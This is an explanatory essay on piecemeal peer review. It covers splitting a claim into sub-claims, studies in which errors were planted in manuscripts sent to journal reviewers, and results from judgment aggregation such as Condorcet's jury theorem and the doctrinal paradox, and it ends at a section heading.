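# Piecemeal peer review: does checking sub-claims separately make collective vetting more reliable?

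## What is piecemeal review, and what is it meant to fix?

Piecemeal review splits a complex claim into smaller ones, has each reviewer check one of them, and combines the findings into a verdict on the whole. Scientific journals mostly use whole review, in which an editor sends the complete paper to a few experts and each of them judges all of it. The case for piecemeal review rests on the suspicion that whole review misses too many errors.

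Piecemeal review differs from the practice called "distributed peer review", in which grant applicants review one another's whole proposals. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford traces that practice to astronomers competing for telescope time and discusses a trial of it at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder.

### A claim and its parts

Suppose campaigners tell a town council: "Closing the high street to cars will cut the town's asthma admissions." This is the main claim, the top-level statement whose truth the review has to settle. The campaigners support it with three sub-claims:

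1. Closing the high street reduces traffic there.
2. Traffic causes most of the pollution there.
3. Less pollution means fewer asthma admissions.

A sub-claim is any statement offered to help support the main claim or another sub-claim, so there can be several layers of them. Evidence supports the lowest layer. Traffic counts from a trial closure might support the first sub-claim, a year of readings from a roadside monitor the second, and hospital records the third. A claim tree is a diagram with the main claim at the top, the sub-claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

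The lines in the tree need checking as much as the boxes do. They represent steps, which are inferences from a set of sub-claims or pieces of evidence to the statement they support. Suppose the campaigners counted cars for one week in term time, before the trial closure, and for one week during the closure, in the school holidays. Both counts may be accurate, but the step from them to sub-claim 1 is faulty because the school run would have stopped in the second week anyway.

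Reviewers can get a piece wrong in two ways. A missed error is a real fault that reviewers pass, as when the reviewer of the traffic counts overlooks the holiday. A false alarm is a sound sub-claim or step that reviewers reject, as when the reviewer of the pollution readings misreads the units and rejects a sub-claim that is correct. Reviewers can easily eliminate one kind of mistake by making more of the other (a reviewer who rejects everything never misses an error), so a fair comparison of two ways of reviewing needs to count both. The best-known studies of journal reviewers count only missed errors.

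### From the split to the verdict

Piecemeal review starts with someone dividing the main claim into a tree of sub-claims and deciding how small to make them. "Traffic causes most of the pollution there" could be left whole or split into three claims: what the monitor recorded, how much exhaust the passing cars emit, and how much the shops' heating contributes. Smaller sub-claims leave each reviewer with less to check, but there are more inferences connecting them, and those need checking too.

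A transport engineer then gets sub-claim 1, an atmospheric chemist gets sub-claim 2 and an epidemiologist gets sub-claim 3, each with the evidence for it. Someone also needs to check whether the three sub-claims together support the main claim. That assignment is the easiest to forget because it falls within nobody's specialism.

Each reviewer now judges one sub-claim and gives reasons. The engineer judges whether these counts show that closure reduces traffic on the high street, sees that the dates overlap with the school holiday, and answers no. The chemist and the epidemiologist approve their sub-claims.

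Someone has to combine one "no" and two "yes" answers into a verdict. The strictest method is the weakest-link rule, under which the council accepts the main claim only if every step in its claim tree passes. Under that rule, the council does not accept the campaigners' case. Their argument does not yet show that closing the street would cut admissions, although closing it might still do so. There are less strict rules, including several kinds of vote, and the choice of rule can change the verdict.

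Last, the campaigners learn which step has the problem and which two weeks of data it concerns. They can repeat the count in term time, and the engineer can check the new figures without anybody reopening the hospital records. In a whole review, a referee might have written that the traffic data were unconvincing, and the next round would have covered the entire paper again.

### How much whole review misses

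Piecemeal review takes extra work, so it matters how badly ordinary review performs. Several groups have measured this by planting errors in a manuscript, sending it to a journal's reviewers and counting how many of the errors they reported.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 reports, which mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none, according to *Time to open up the black box of peer review*, an editorial by Smith (1997), then the BMJ's editor. The trial was designed to test two reforms: hiding the authors' names from reviewers, and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither helped reviewers find more weaknesses, and the group averages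 all fell between 1.7 and 2.1.

The study also found, as a side result, that reviewers who did not know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0), although they found about as many weaknesses as other reviewers. This is weak evidence because the interval just reaches 1.0, which would mean no difference. But it suggests that overall verdicts can differ even when reviewers find the same number of faults. Deriving the verdict from the list of faults would at least make such a discrepancy visible.

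William Baxt and colleagues, also in 1998, tested reviewers with a fictitious manuscript containing deliberate errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites this figure as a sign of how unevenly reviewers spot flaws. In a claim tree, this error would be in the topmost step, and most reviewers missed it even though they had the whole argument in front of them.

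The largest of the three studies came a decade later. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers, one at a time. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. The average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers had training between papers, either face to face or from a self-teaching package, but it made only a slight difference. Nearly a quarter of the reviewers identified one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026).

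A reasonable objection to these counts is that they measure only what reviewers wrote down, and some reviewers surely saw more. Times Higher Education printed a letter from one of the reviewers whom the BMJ had tested without their knowledge. This reviewer had told the journal that the paper was beyond saving, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if anybody wanted a fuller list. This was a sensible response, but it scored three out of eight in the results.

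This can't easily explain most of the shortfall, though. A reviewer who stops early because the paper is hopeless recommends rejection, so reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to cut their lists short. Yet in the study by Schroter and colleagues, they found fewer errors than the reviewers who did. For example, over 60% of the rejecting reviewers reported the most commonly caught error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

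Could an editor simply recruit more reviewers? The first paper gives a detection rate of about 29% per reviewer per major error. If three such reviewers searched independently, and all the errors were equally hard to find, together they would catch about 64% of them:

$$1 - (1 - 0.287)^3 \approx 0.64$$

Some errors are harder to find than others. Many reviewers find the biased assignment, while errors about the context of a study mostly get past everyone, so the second and third reviewers spend much of their effort finding the same errors as the first. 64% is therefore an upper limit for independent reviewers. Piecemeal review is based on the hope that reviewers would find more errors if each were assigned a different part of the paper.

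### How far reviewers agree

Agreement between reviewers is a second yardstick. It is a weaker one, since two people can agree on a wrong answer. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. They reported two averages. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reviewers' agreement accounts for, was 0.34. So about two thirds of the variation was disagreement among reviewers of the same manuscript. The other average was Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ with the rate $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

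$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.17. If two reviewers each accept half of all papers, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58.5%. True agreement may be lower, because the studies with more manuscripts tended to report less agreement.

However, kappa is known to be low when reviewers give the same recommendation most of the time, even if they usually agree. If two reviewers each recommend revision nine times out of ten, they would agree on 82% of papers by chance, so a pair who agree on 85% have a kappa of only about 0.17. Reviewers whose recommendations are almost random could get the same score. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* makes a similar criticism using data from a German journal. By an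 alternative statistic, the journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. So "reviewers barely agree" is too strong as a general statement, and the planted errors are the better evidence that something is wrong.

A statistician and a clinician may also give a paper different overall marks even though each is right about the parts they understand. If so, separate findings on separate parts would preserve information that a single mark loses. But asking narrower questions doesn't by itself produce agreement. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. On 107 manuscripts, by a measure that gives credit for partial agreement, they agreed 72% of the time about flow and structure. They agreed less often on the questions that bear most on whether a paper is true, with 53% agreement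 about whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% about the statistics. Each reviewer in the pilot still had to assess the whole paper, which piecemeal review would change.

### Active design reviews and linked claims

*Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes an early form of piecemeal review, which the US Naval Research Laboratory used while redeveloping the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. Parnas and Weiss criticise conventional design reviews for problems that referees of long papers will recognise. Reviewers received a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead and read what they could. Specialists in one aspect of the system had to judge all of it. The whole team shared responsibility, so no part got close scrutiny, and reviewers who felt out of their depth could keep quiet.

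The laboratory's team divided both the design and the questions for reviewers. They split the module handling the aircraft's devices into 23 submodules, each with its own review. A hardware expert checked whether the designers' stated assumptions would still hold if a device were replaced. A programmer who had worked with such devices checked whether the list of assumptions was complete. An avionics programmer compared the assumptions with the functions that relied on them.

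The designers also wrote questions that nobody could answer without doing the reading, such as "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" If asked only whether there was such an assumption, a reviewer could simply say yes. *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs* (Clements, 2000) gives more examples. In an active review, reviewers write down the error conditions for every program, whereas in a conventional review they are asked only whether the designers have defined them. After the questionnaires, designers and reviewers met in small groups, sometimes one to one, and the designers then revised the documents.

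Parnas and Weiss report that their method found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts and had no comparison group. A lecture slide from the University of Washington, *Active design reviews*, repeats a rule of thumb from the software researchers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili that reviews in which each reader takes an assigned perspective catch 35% more defects than undirected ones. This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a trial. Parnas and Weiss also asked a few people for overall reviews, in case the questionnaires had all missed an important question.

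Unlike a design review, which can stop at a list of defects, a review of the high-street claim has to reach a verdict, so the reviewers' findings need to stay attached to a map of the argument. Later proposals provide such a map. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) describes the nanopublication, a format that dates from 2010. Each nanopublication is a small machine-readable package containing an assertion, such as a single scientific claim; the provenance of that assertion, such as the methods behind it; and a record of who created the package and when. "Traffic causes most of the pollution there" could be one such assertion. In journalism, Nieman Lab's *Hacking consensus* (2012) proposed splitting opinion columns into their separate claims, collecting links for and against each, and shading each one between green and red according to its reliability.

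Bucur, Kuhn and Ceolin (2019), in *Peer Reviewing Revisited*, applied the approach to the reviews themselves. In their model, every comment links to the exact passage it concerns and has labels for whether it addresses content or style, whether the author must act on it, and how much it matters on a scale from 1 to 5. They applied the labels to reviews of 35 published computer-science papers and asked the original reviewers to classify one of their own comments. Other people who classified the same comments from the text alone often read them differently, which is a reason to have reviewers attach the labels as they write. *A Unified Nanopublication Model for Effective and User-Friendly Access to the Elements* (2020) added a prototype screen on which journal editors could weigh such comments part by part. Rich (2024), in *Peer Review for Generating Structured Data*, goes further and proposes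 that some experts only chart how a paper's claims connect, without judging its quality.

These proposals deal with splitting a claim and attaching comments to the pieces. Only trials of claim-by-claim review can settle whether reviewers who work this way catch more faults.

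## When do votes on the parts beat votes on the whole?

Part of the answer follows from probability theory, without trials. The starting point is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting yes or no on one question with a right answer, such as whether closing the high street reduced traffic there.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem needs two assumptions. One is competence: every voter has the same probability $p$ of answering correctly, whether the right answer is yes or no, and $p$ is above one half but below 1. The other is independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Given both, a majority of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is likelier to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. For $n$ voters, that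 chance is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p = 0.65$, a majority of three is right 72% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 99.9% of the time. In *Collective Wisdom*, Christian List compares the voters to tosses of a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, ten tosses often produce five heads or fewer, but a thousand tosses almost never produce 500 or fewer.

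By the same theorem, if each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. If three reviewers with the BMJ reviewers' 29% detection rate voted independently on whether a given step was faulty, the majority would catch the fault only 20% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer alone. Letting a single objection decide would catch far more faults but also raise more false alarms.

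Those reviewers were searching a whole paper without being told where to look. Someone asked directly about one step may well be right more than half the time, and voting on the parts is a good idea only if that is true.

### The doctrinal paradox

Most claims that need reviewing have several parts, and the majority votes on the parts can contradict the majority vote on the whole. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

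| | Valid contract? | Action broke it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both sub-claims and rejects the main claim that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox.

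If the court uses a premise-based procedure, it votes on each sub-claim, derives the verdict on the main claim from those votes, and finds the defendant liable. The defendant wins if the court instead uses a conclusion-based procedure, in which each member judges the main claim and the majority verdict stands.

List retells an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether the new parliament should have a second chamber. The Assembly had three factions of roughly equal size. The reactionaries thought a second chamber would stabilise the regime, which they didn't want. The moderates also thought it would, but they wanted stability. The radicals wanted stability too, but thought a second chamber would undermine it. So two of the three factions wanted stability, and two believed a second chamber would bring it. But the Assembly voted on the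 second chamber itself and rejected it.

Franz Dietrich and List proved that very few voting rules can avoid a choice between the parts and the whole. Suppose a rule has to work for any consistent set of individual opinions, reach a verdict on every statement, and decide each statement by the same method, using only the votes on that statement. When the statements are linked as they are in a typical argument, the only such rules that guarantee a consistent result copy a single person's opinions or reverse them. For an argument with two sub-claims, a group can avoid the choice by requiring a majority of more than two thirds on every statement, but then it will often reach no verdict. Otherwise it has to give priority to the parts or to the whole.

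### Two sub-claims at 65%

List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose the main claim is true if and only if two sub-claims are both true. Each reviewer has a 0.65 chance of judging each sub-claim correctly, and being right about one doesn't make a reviewer more likely to be right about the other. If the main claim is true, a reviewer who works through the sub-claims will accept it only after judging both correctly, and the chance of that is

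$$0.65^2 = 0.4225$$

So the reviewers are competent on each part, in Condorcet's sense, but not on the whole. The theorem therefore works for a group that votes on the parts and against a group that votes on the whole. With List's figures, groups of different sizes would accept a true main claim this often:

| Reviewers | Voting on the whole | Voting on the parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
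| 3 | 38% | 52% |
| 11 | 30% | 72% |
| 101 | 6% | over 99% |

The problem gets worse with more sub-claims. Votes on the whole improve as the group grows only if each reviewer is right about each sub-claim more than 71% of the time when there are two sub-claims, 79% when there are three (as in the high-street case), and 93% when there are ten.

However, the table covers only true main claims. Voting on the whole is very good at rejecting false ones, since a reviewer who doubts either sub-claim votes no. If one of the two sub-claims is false, eleven reviewers voting on the whole would wrongly accept the main claim about 2% of the time, compared with about 13% if they voted on the parts. With eleven reviewers, then, voting on the parts reduces wrongful rejections from 70% to 28% but lets more false claims through. Voting on the parts makes both kinds of mistake rare only in a much larger group,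 such as 101 reviewers, which few journals can find.

The better procedure therefore depends on which mistake is worse. List gives the example of a university that grants tenure only to people who excel at both teaching and research. A university that wants to protect its reputation should have the committee vote directly on tenure, while a candidate should hope for separate votes on teaching and research.

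The figure of 0.42 also depends on reviewers judging the two sub-claims independently, but a careful reviewer is probably careful about both. If the correlation between being right about one and being right about the other were above about 0.34, each reviewer would recognise a true main claim more than half the time. Adding reviewers would then make votes on the whole more reliable too.

*Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2011) proves a more general result in favour of voting on the parts. If all members are equally competent and judge independently, the premise-based procedure gets every sub-claim and the verdict right more often than any other unbiased procedure, for any size of group and any number of sub-claims. "Unbiased" here means that reversing every member's answer on a sub-claim would reverse the group's answer on it.

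That condition means the theorem doesn't cover some rules that reviewers may want. For example, an editor may let a single objection block a sub-claim, deliberately biasing the rule to miss fewer errors. The advantage is also often small. Hartmann and Sprenger report that the premise-based procedure was often only marginally more reliable than one in which members vote for complete sets of answers ("there was a contract, but the defendant did not break it") and the most popular set wins.

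### Dividing the reviewers

So far every reviewer has judged every sub-claim. Piecemeal review is closer to what List calls the distributed premise-based procedure, in which a separate subgroup votes on each sub-claim. Reviewers who concentrate on one sub-claim may judge it better, but dividing them this way leaves fewer votes on each.

In List's example, twenty people each have a 0.6 chance of being right about each of two sub-claims. If all twenty vote on both, the group is right about each with probability 0.7553. If they split into two groups of ten, one for each sub-claim, and concentrating on one sub-claim raises each person's reliability to 0.7, each group is right with probability 0.8497. The chance of getting both sub-claims right rises from 57% to 72%. These figures count ties as failures. If a coin toss broke ties instead, the probabilities for each sub-claim would be about 0.81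 and 0.90, so splitting the group would still be more reliable.

List also calculated how reliable specialists have to be to make up for their smaller numbers:

| Reliability before specialising | Two sub-claims, 50 people | Three sub-claims, 51 people | Four sub-claims, 52 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5281 | 0.5343 | 0.5394 |
| 0.60 | 0.6393 | 0.6682 | 0.6915 |
| 0.75 | 0.8315 | 0.8776 | 0.9098 |

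He concludes that a relatively small gain is enough. That is fair for the top row, where the specialists need to improve by only one or two percentage points, but less convincing for the bottom right corner, where they have to cut their error rate from 25% to 9%. However, a majority of fifty people who are each right 75% of the time is already almost never wrong, so there is little to gain from dividing them.

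Peer review usually involves about three people. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, study small groups in which some members judge one sub-claim and others judge two. Their example is a hiring committee that will appoint Alice only if two of her papers are both excellent. The committee has a day to decide. Professor 1 spends the whole day on the first paper and judges it excellent. Professors 2 and 3 read both papers and think the first one isn't excellent. The problem is whether the two hurried readers should outvote the careful one.

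Let $q$ be the probability that someone who judges only one sub-claim is right about it, and $p$ the probability for someone who judges both, with $q$ greater than $p$ and both above one half. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that the most accurate rule is a weighted vote on each sub-claim, from which the group then derives its verdict. The weights are

$$w_{\text{one}} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{both}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

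These weights follow from how votes change the odds. If someone who is right with probability $q$ says yes, the odds that yes is correct go up by a factor of $q/(1-q)$. The factors for independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add. If $p = 0.6$, the two hurried professors together shift the odds by a factor of $1.5^2 = 2.25$. Professor 1, the specialist, shifts them by a factor of 2.33 if $q = 0.7$, and so should prevail. If $q = 0.68$, the factor is 2.13, and the two hurried professors should prevail.

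The same reasoning helps to decide who should read what. If all three people judge both sub-claims, the majority is right about each with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. The alternative is to give each sub-claim to one specialist and have the third person judge both. A specialist always outweighs one generalist, so the group is then right about each sub-claim with probability $q$. Two of the three should therefore specialise if

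$$q > p^2(3-2p)$$

When $p = 0.6$, this threshold is 0.648, so a gain of five percentage points in each person's accuracy justifies the split. When $p = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.896, so specialising has to roughly halve each person's error rate.

This threshold applies to the high-street case too. The council could ask the engineer, the chemist and the epidemiologist to vote on all three sub-claims, or give each of them one. Splitting the sub-claims is better if a specialist working alone is more reliable than a majority of three people, two of whom are outside their field. That seems likely for how much exhaust a car emits, but less obvious for whether a traffic count overlapped with the school holidays, which any of the three could have noticed.

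Terzopoulou and Endriss also report the best assignments for groups of 5 to 15, and in every case they list, at most three people should judge both sub-claims. This can't be right for people who lose little accuracy by judging both. For five people with $p = 0.66$ and $q = 0.70$, their table assigns four to specialise. By their formula, the group is then right about each sub-claim 76.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% if all five judge both. List's table supports a safer conclusion, that specialising makes the group more reliable if it improves each person's accuracy enough.

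### When the vote on the whole is more reliable

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare voting on the parts with voting on the whole by how often each reaches the correct verdict, regardless of the reasons behind it. Voting on the parts is usually more reliable, but voting on the whole can do better when there are few voters, the voters aren't very competent, and the sub-claims are seldom true.

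For example, suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time about each of two sub-claims, and each sub-claim is true half the time. In Bovens and Rabinowicz's model, voting on the whole gives the correct verdict 73% of the time and voting on the parts 71%. With 101 voters, voting on the whole is correct 75% of the time and voting on the parts 98%.

Voting on the whole does well in the small group because some mistakes don't affect the verdict. Suppose the contract was valid but the defendant didn't break it. A judge who gets both facts wrong still correctly concludes that the defendant isn't liable. If correct verdicts count only when the reasons are also correct, voting on the parts is always better in this model. In the three-voter example, voting on the parts succeeds 42% of the time, compared with 30% for voting on the whole.

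In the small-group example, though, the main claim is true only a quarter of the time, so a committee that rejected everything unread would be right 75% of the time and beat both procedures. For this reason, List objects to Bovens and Rabinowicz's measure. A test for a very rare disease that always comes back negative is nearly always correct but useless. He prefers to measure separately how often a procedure accepts true claims and how often it rejects false ones.

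Hartmann and Sprenger argue that the reasons for a correct verdict can matter, depending on what happens afterwards. A rejected job applicant can contest a decision that rests on a false reason, even if the applicant was unsuitable. A referee who recommends the right decision may still lose the editor's trust by calling an argument invalid when its real weakness is a doubtful premise. In piecemeal review, a wrong reason will also lead authors to revise the wrong part of the paper.

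List's own case for voting on the whole is stronger because it doesn't depend on lucky mistakes. He imagines a space agency's experts deciding whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Suppose one of ten components is faulty, and each expert has a 60% chance of realising that something is wrong but only a 30% chance of identifying the faulty component. A large group voting on whether the shuttle is safe will almost certainly ground it. If the same group votes on each component separately, a majority will clear all ten, including the faulty one, and the shuttle will fly. Specialists who each examined one component might find the fault, but only if concentrating on it raised their chance of spotting it above 50%. Parnas and Weiss's precaution of asking a few people for an overall review therefore makes sense.

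Something similar happens when reviewers find different faults. List discusses an example from philosopher Philip Pettit in which three judges must decide whether to order a retrial. One judge thinks the confession was forced, another thinks some of the evidence was inadmissible, and the third thinks the court broke some other rule of due process. All three want a retrial, but if they vote on each alleged flaw separately, two of the three judges reject each one and the original trial stands.

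Three referees who each report a different fatal flaw are in the same position. This must be common, given how few of the planted errors each BMJ reviewer reported. The editor should have someone check each flaw rather than dismiss it because the other two referees didn't mention it.

### Shared errors

Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. Reviewers read the same paper, often learned from the same textbooks, and may share blind spots. If one traffic count in ten contains a fault that misleads every reader, a panel of any size will be wrong at least 10% of the time, because extra votes cancel only the mistakes that reviewers make separately.

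Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the theorem tolerates some dependence and still holds when opinion leaders influence voters, as long as that influence isn't overwhelming. But Dietrich has argued that no situation justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Social Epistemology*, attribute the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to inappropriate assumptions, although more defensible versions of the theorem still favour groups over individuals.

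Dividing the work could make shared errors more or less common. Three atmospheric chemists may all rely on the same model of exhaust emissions, so their votes on the pollution sub-claim provide little more evidence than one vote would. An outsider would judge the sub-claim less accurately on average but might not share the chemists' errors.

### Strategic votes

The calculations also assume that people vote honestly. In the contract case, Judge B believes that there was a valid contract but that the defendant didn't break it. The defendant loses under the premise-based procedure. But if Judge B votes, against her own belief, that there was no valid contract, she changes the majority on that question and gets the verdict she considers correct. She has no reason to lie under the conclusion-based procedure.

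List reports a result he proved with Dietrich. If all the members care only about the verdict, each will vote yes on every sub-claim if they accept the main claim, and no on every sub-claim if they don't. The premise-based procedure then always gives the same verdict as the conclusion-based one, so it loses its advantage. List suggests that public discussion may discourage such voting because people risk being caught, but he leaves open how far anyone can rely on that.

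Terzopoulou and Endriss consider three motives and reach more reassuring results for their weighted vote. People who want the group to be right do best by voting honestly, provided the others do. People who want to be seen agreeing with the group also do best by voting honestly if they don't know how the others voted, but may lie if they know. People who want the group to adopt their own opinions have no reason to lie when someone else assigns the sub-claims. If they can choose what to judge, they may hide their opinion on one sub-claim to get a specialist's weight on the other.

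This suggests that in piecemeal review, an editor should assign the sub-claims and reviewers shouldn't see one another's findings before submitting their own. Neither precaution would stop Judge B, because she cares about the verdict, whereas the people in Terzopoulou and Endriss's third group want to win on the sub-claims they judged. Dividing the work could even give someone like her more power. If each sub-claim has one reviewer and the council follows the weakest-link rule, a single hostile reviewer can block the main claim, while a friendly one can approve only one part of it.

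### Who chooses the sub-claims

Whoever divides up the claim and assigns the parts also has power over the verdict. There are six ways to give the two questions in the contract case to two different judges, and three of them make the defendant liable. If Judge B decides whether there was a contract and Judge C decides whether the defendant broke it, the defendant loses, even though both judges think the defendant should win.

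Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a premise-based procedure can also give different verdicts depending on how finely the argument is divided. Suppose five councillors are considering whether closing the high street would reduce traffic there without causing jams elsewhere. Two think it would because drivers would switch to the bus, two think it would because drivers would use the bypass, and the fifth expects jams. If the council votes on this sub-claim as a whole, it passes by four votes to one. If the clerk splits it into "drivers would switch to the bus" and "drivers would use the bypass", each explanation loses by three votes to two, and the case for closing the street fails even though no councillor has changed their mind.

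## How does a fault in one sub-claim affect the main claim?

The effect of a fault depends on how the sub-claims support the main claim. The councillors had two explanations for why traffic would fall, the bus and the bypass, and either would have been enough. The campaigners' argument about asthma holds only if all three of its sub-claims are true. If closing the high street doesn't reduce traffic there, their argument fails no matter how much pollution traffic causes.

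### Joint and independent support

Sub-claims are jointly needed if the argument fails whenever any one of them is false. Independent lines of support can each support the main claim alone. For example, if the campaigners added figures from a neighbouring town that closed its own high street, the engineer could reject the campaigners' own traffic counts and still accept that closure reduces traffic.

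Suppose a claim has two lines of support, each based on figures from a different town, and each has a 20% chance of being unsound. If their faults are independent, both are unsound only 4% of the time. But if the same consultant used the same unreliable sensors in both towns, both could be unsound as much as 20% of the time, and the second town's figures would then add no support.

The weakest-link rule suits only sub-claims that are all needed to support the main claim. If the council applied it to every line in the tree, it would reject the campaigners' case because of the bad counts, even if the neighbouring town's figures were good. So whoever draws the tree has to mark which sub-claims are alternatives.

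The main claim may be true even if a sub-claim its argument needs is false. Suppose the chemist finds that shop heating causes most of the pollution and traffic causes only 40%. Sub-claim 2 is then false and the argument fails as written, but removing 40% of the pollution might still cut asthma admissions. A false sub-claim proves the main claim false only if the main claim can't be true without it, as in the contract case, where a defendant who never had a contract can't have broken one.

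Let $S$ mean that all the sub-claims are true and $M$ that the main claim is true. If the sub-claims together guarantee the main claim, then

$$P(M) = P(S) + P(\text{not } S) \times P(M \mid \text{not } S)$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that all the sub-claims are true, and a 30% chance that closure would cut admissions if any of them is false. The main claim then has a 72% chance of being true. If a reviewer refutes one sub-claim, that chance falls to roughly 30%, which is what the council would have believed without the campaigners' argument.

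### False sub-claims and broken steps

The philosopher John Pollock used the word "defeater" for information that obliges someone to give up a conclusion they had good reason to draw. His *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be true. In his example, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, and then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement removes a reason to think that not all swans are white, but it gives no reason to think that they all are.

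The school holiday is an undercutting defeater. It undermines the inference from the counts to sub-claim 1 but doesn't show that traffic stayed the same. If a new count in term time showed as many cars during the closure as before, that would be a rebutting defeater.

The difference matters when there is other evidence for the conclusion. An undercutting defeater affects one inference, so the holiday doesn't weaken the neighbouring town's figures. A rebutting defeater counts against every argument for the conclusion, so if the new count shows no fall in traffic, the council has to weigh it against the neighbouring town's figures too.

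Reviewers' objections can also be wrong. If the engineer looked up the wrong school's term dates, the objection fails and the counts are good evidence again. Pollock holds that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. If two equally reliable people disagree about, say, whether it is raining, he recommends believing neither. An editor with two contradictory reviews and nothing else to go on should do the same.

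*Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that these categories leave out some important ways of attacking an argument, so they may not cover everything a reviewer does. It still helps to record at least whether an objection concerns the evidence, the conclusion or the step between them, since each calls for a different repair.

### How doubts add up

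Suppose an argument needs ten sub-claims, and each has a 0.95 chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If they aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. To see why, imagine 100 equally likely situations, with each sub-claim false in five of them. If all ten sub-claims are false in the same five situations, everything is true in the other 95. If each is false in a different five, at least one sub-claim is false in 50 situations. In general, for sub-claims with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

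$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The main claim can be more probable than this, since it may be true for other reasons.

*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) examines how low a conclusion's probability can be, given the probabilities of its premises. It defines a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If the argument needs every premise, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal that sum, up to a maximum of 1. So if an argument needs all twenty of its premises and each has a probability of 0.95, the conclusion's probability could be 0. For example, in a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 95% chance of losing,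 but "every ticket will lose" is certainly false.

The lottery is an extreme case because if one ticket wins, the others must lose. Sub-claims in a real argument are more likely to fail together, for instance because the same careless author wrote them all, which makes the chance that all are true higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Adams and Levine point out that independence is an assumption about the world. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if its logic is valid but its conclusion is only probable given that assumption.

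Redundancy helps protect a main claim from faults in its sub-claims, even when those faults aren't independent. Suppose a conclusion needs any two of three premises, each with a 10% chance of being false. The chance that the conclusion is false is at most 15%, or at most 2.8% if the errors are independent. Now suppose 1,000 people tell a telephone survey that they are Democrats, and each report has a 2% chance of being wrong. It would be rash to conclude that all 1,000 are Democrats, but the claim that more than 900 are has at most a 20% chance of being false, however the errors are related.

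Adams and Levine use the same mathematics to derive a weight for each premise, which measures how much its uncertainty adds to the conclusion's maximum uncertainty. An essential premise has a weight of 1 and an irrelevant one has a weight of 0. In the two-out-of-three case, with equal uncertainties, each premise has a weight of one half. They suggest taking the most care over the premises with the largest weights, which is sensible advice for an editor with too few reviewers.

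*Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) uses a very different rule, the "weakest link principle", under which an argument is exactly as strong as its weakest premise or inference. This principle gives a degree of support, whereas the weakest-link rule gives a yes or no. If those degrees were probabilities, ten sub-claims at 0.95 would support the conclusion to 0.95, and so would a hundred. That matches the most favourable case above, but it is far too optimistic when the sub-claims can fail separately. Pollock also denies that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it more than either does alone, which is hard to reconcile with the 4% figure for two separate lines of evidence.

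### Tracing what depends on a withdrawn statement

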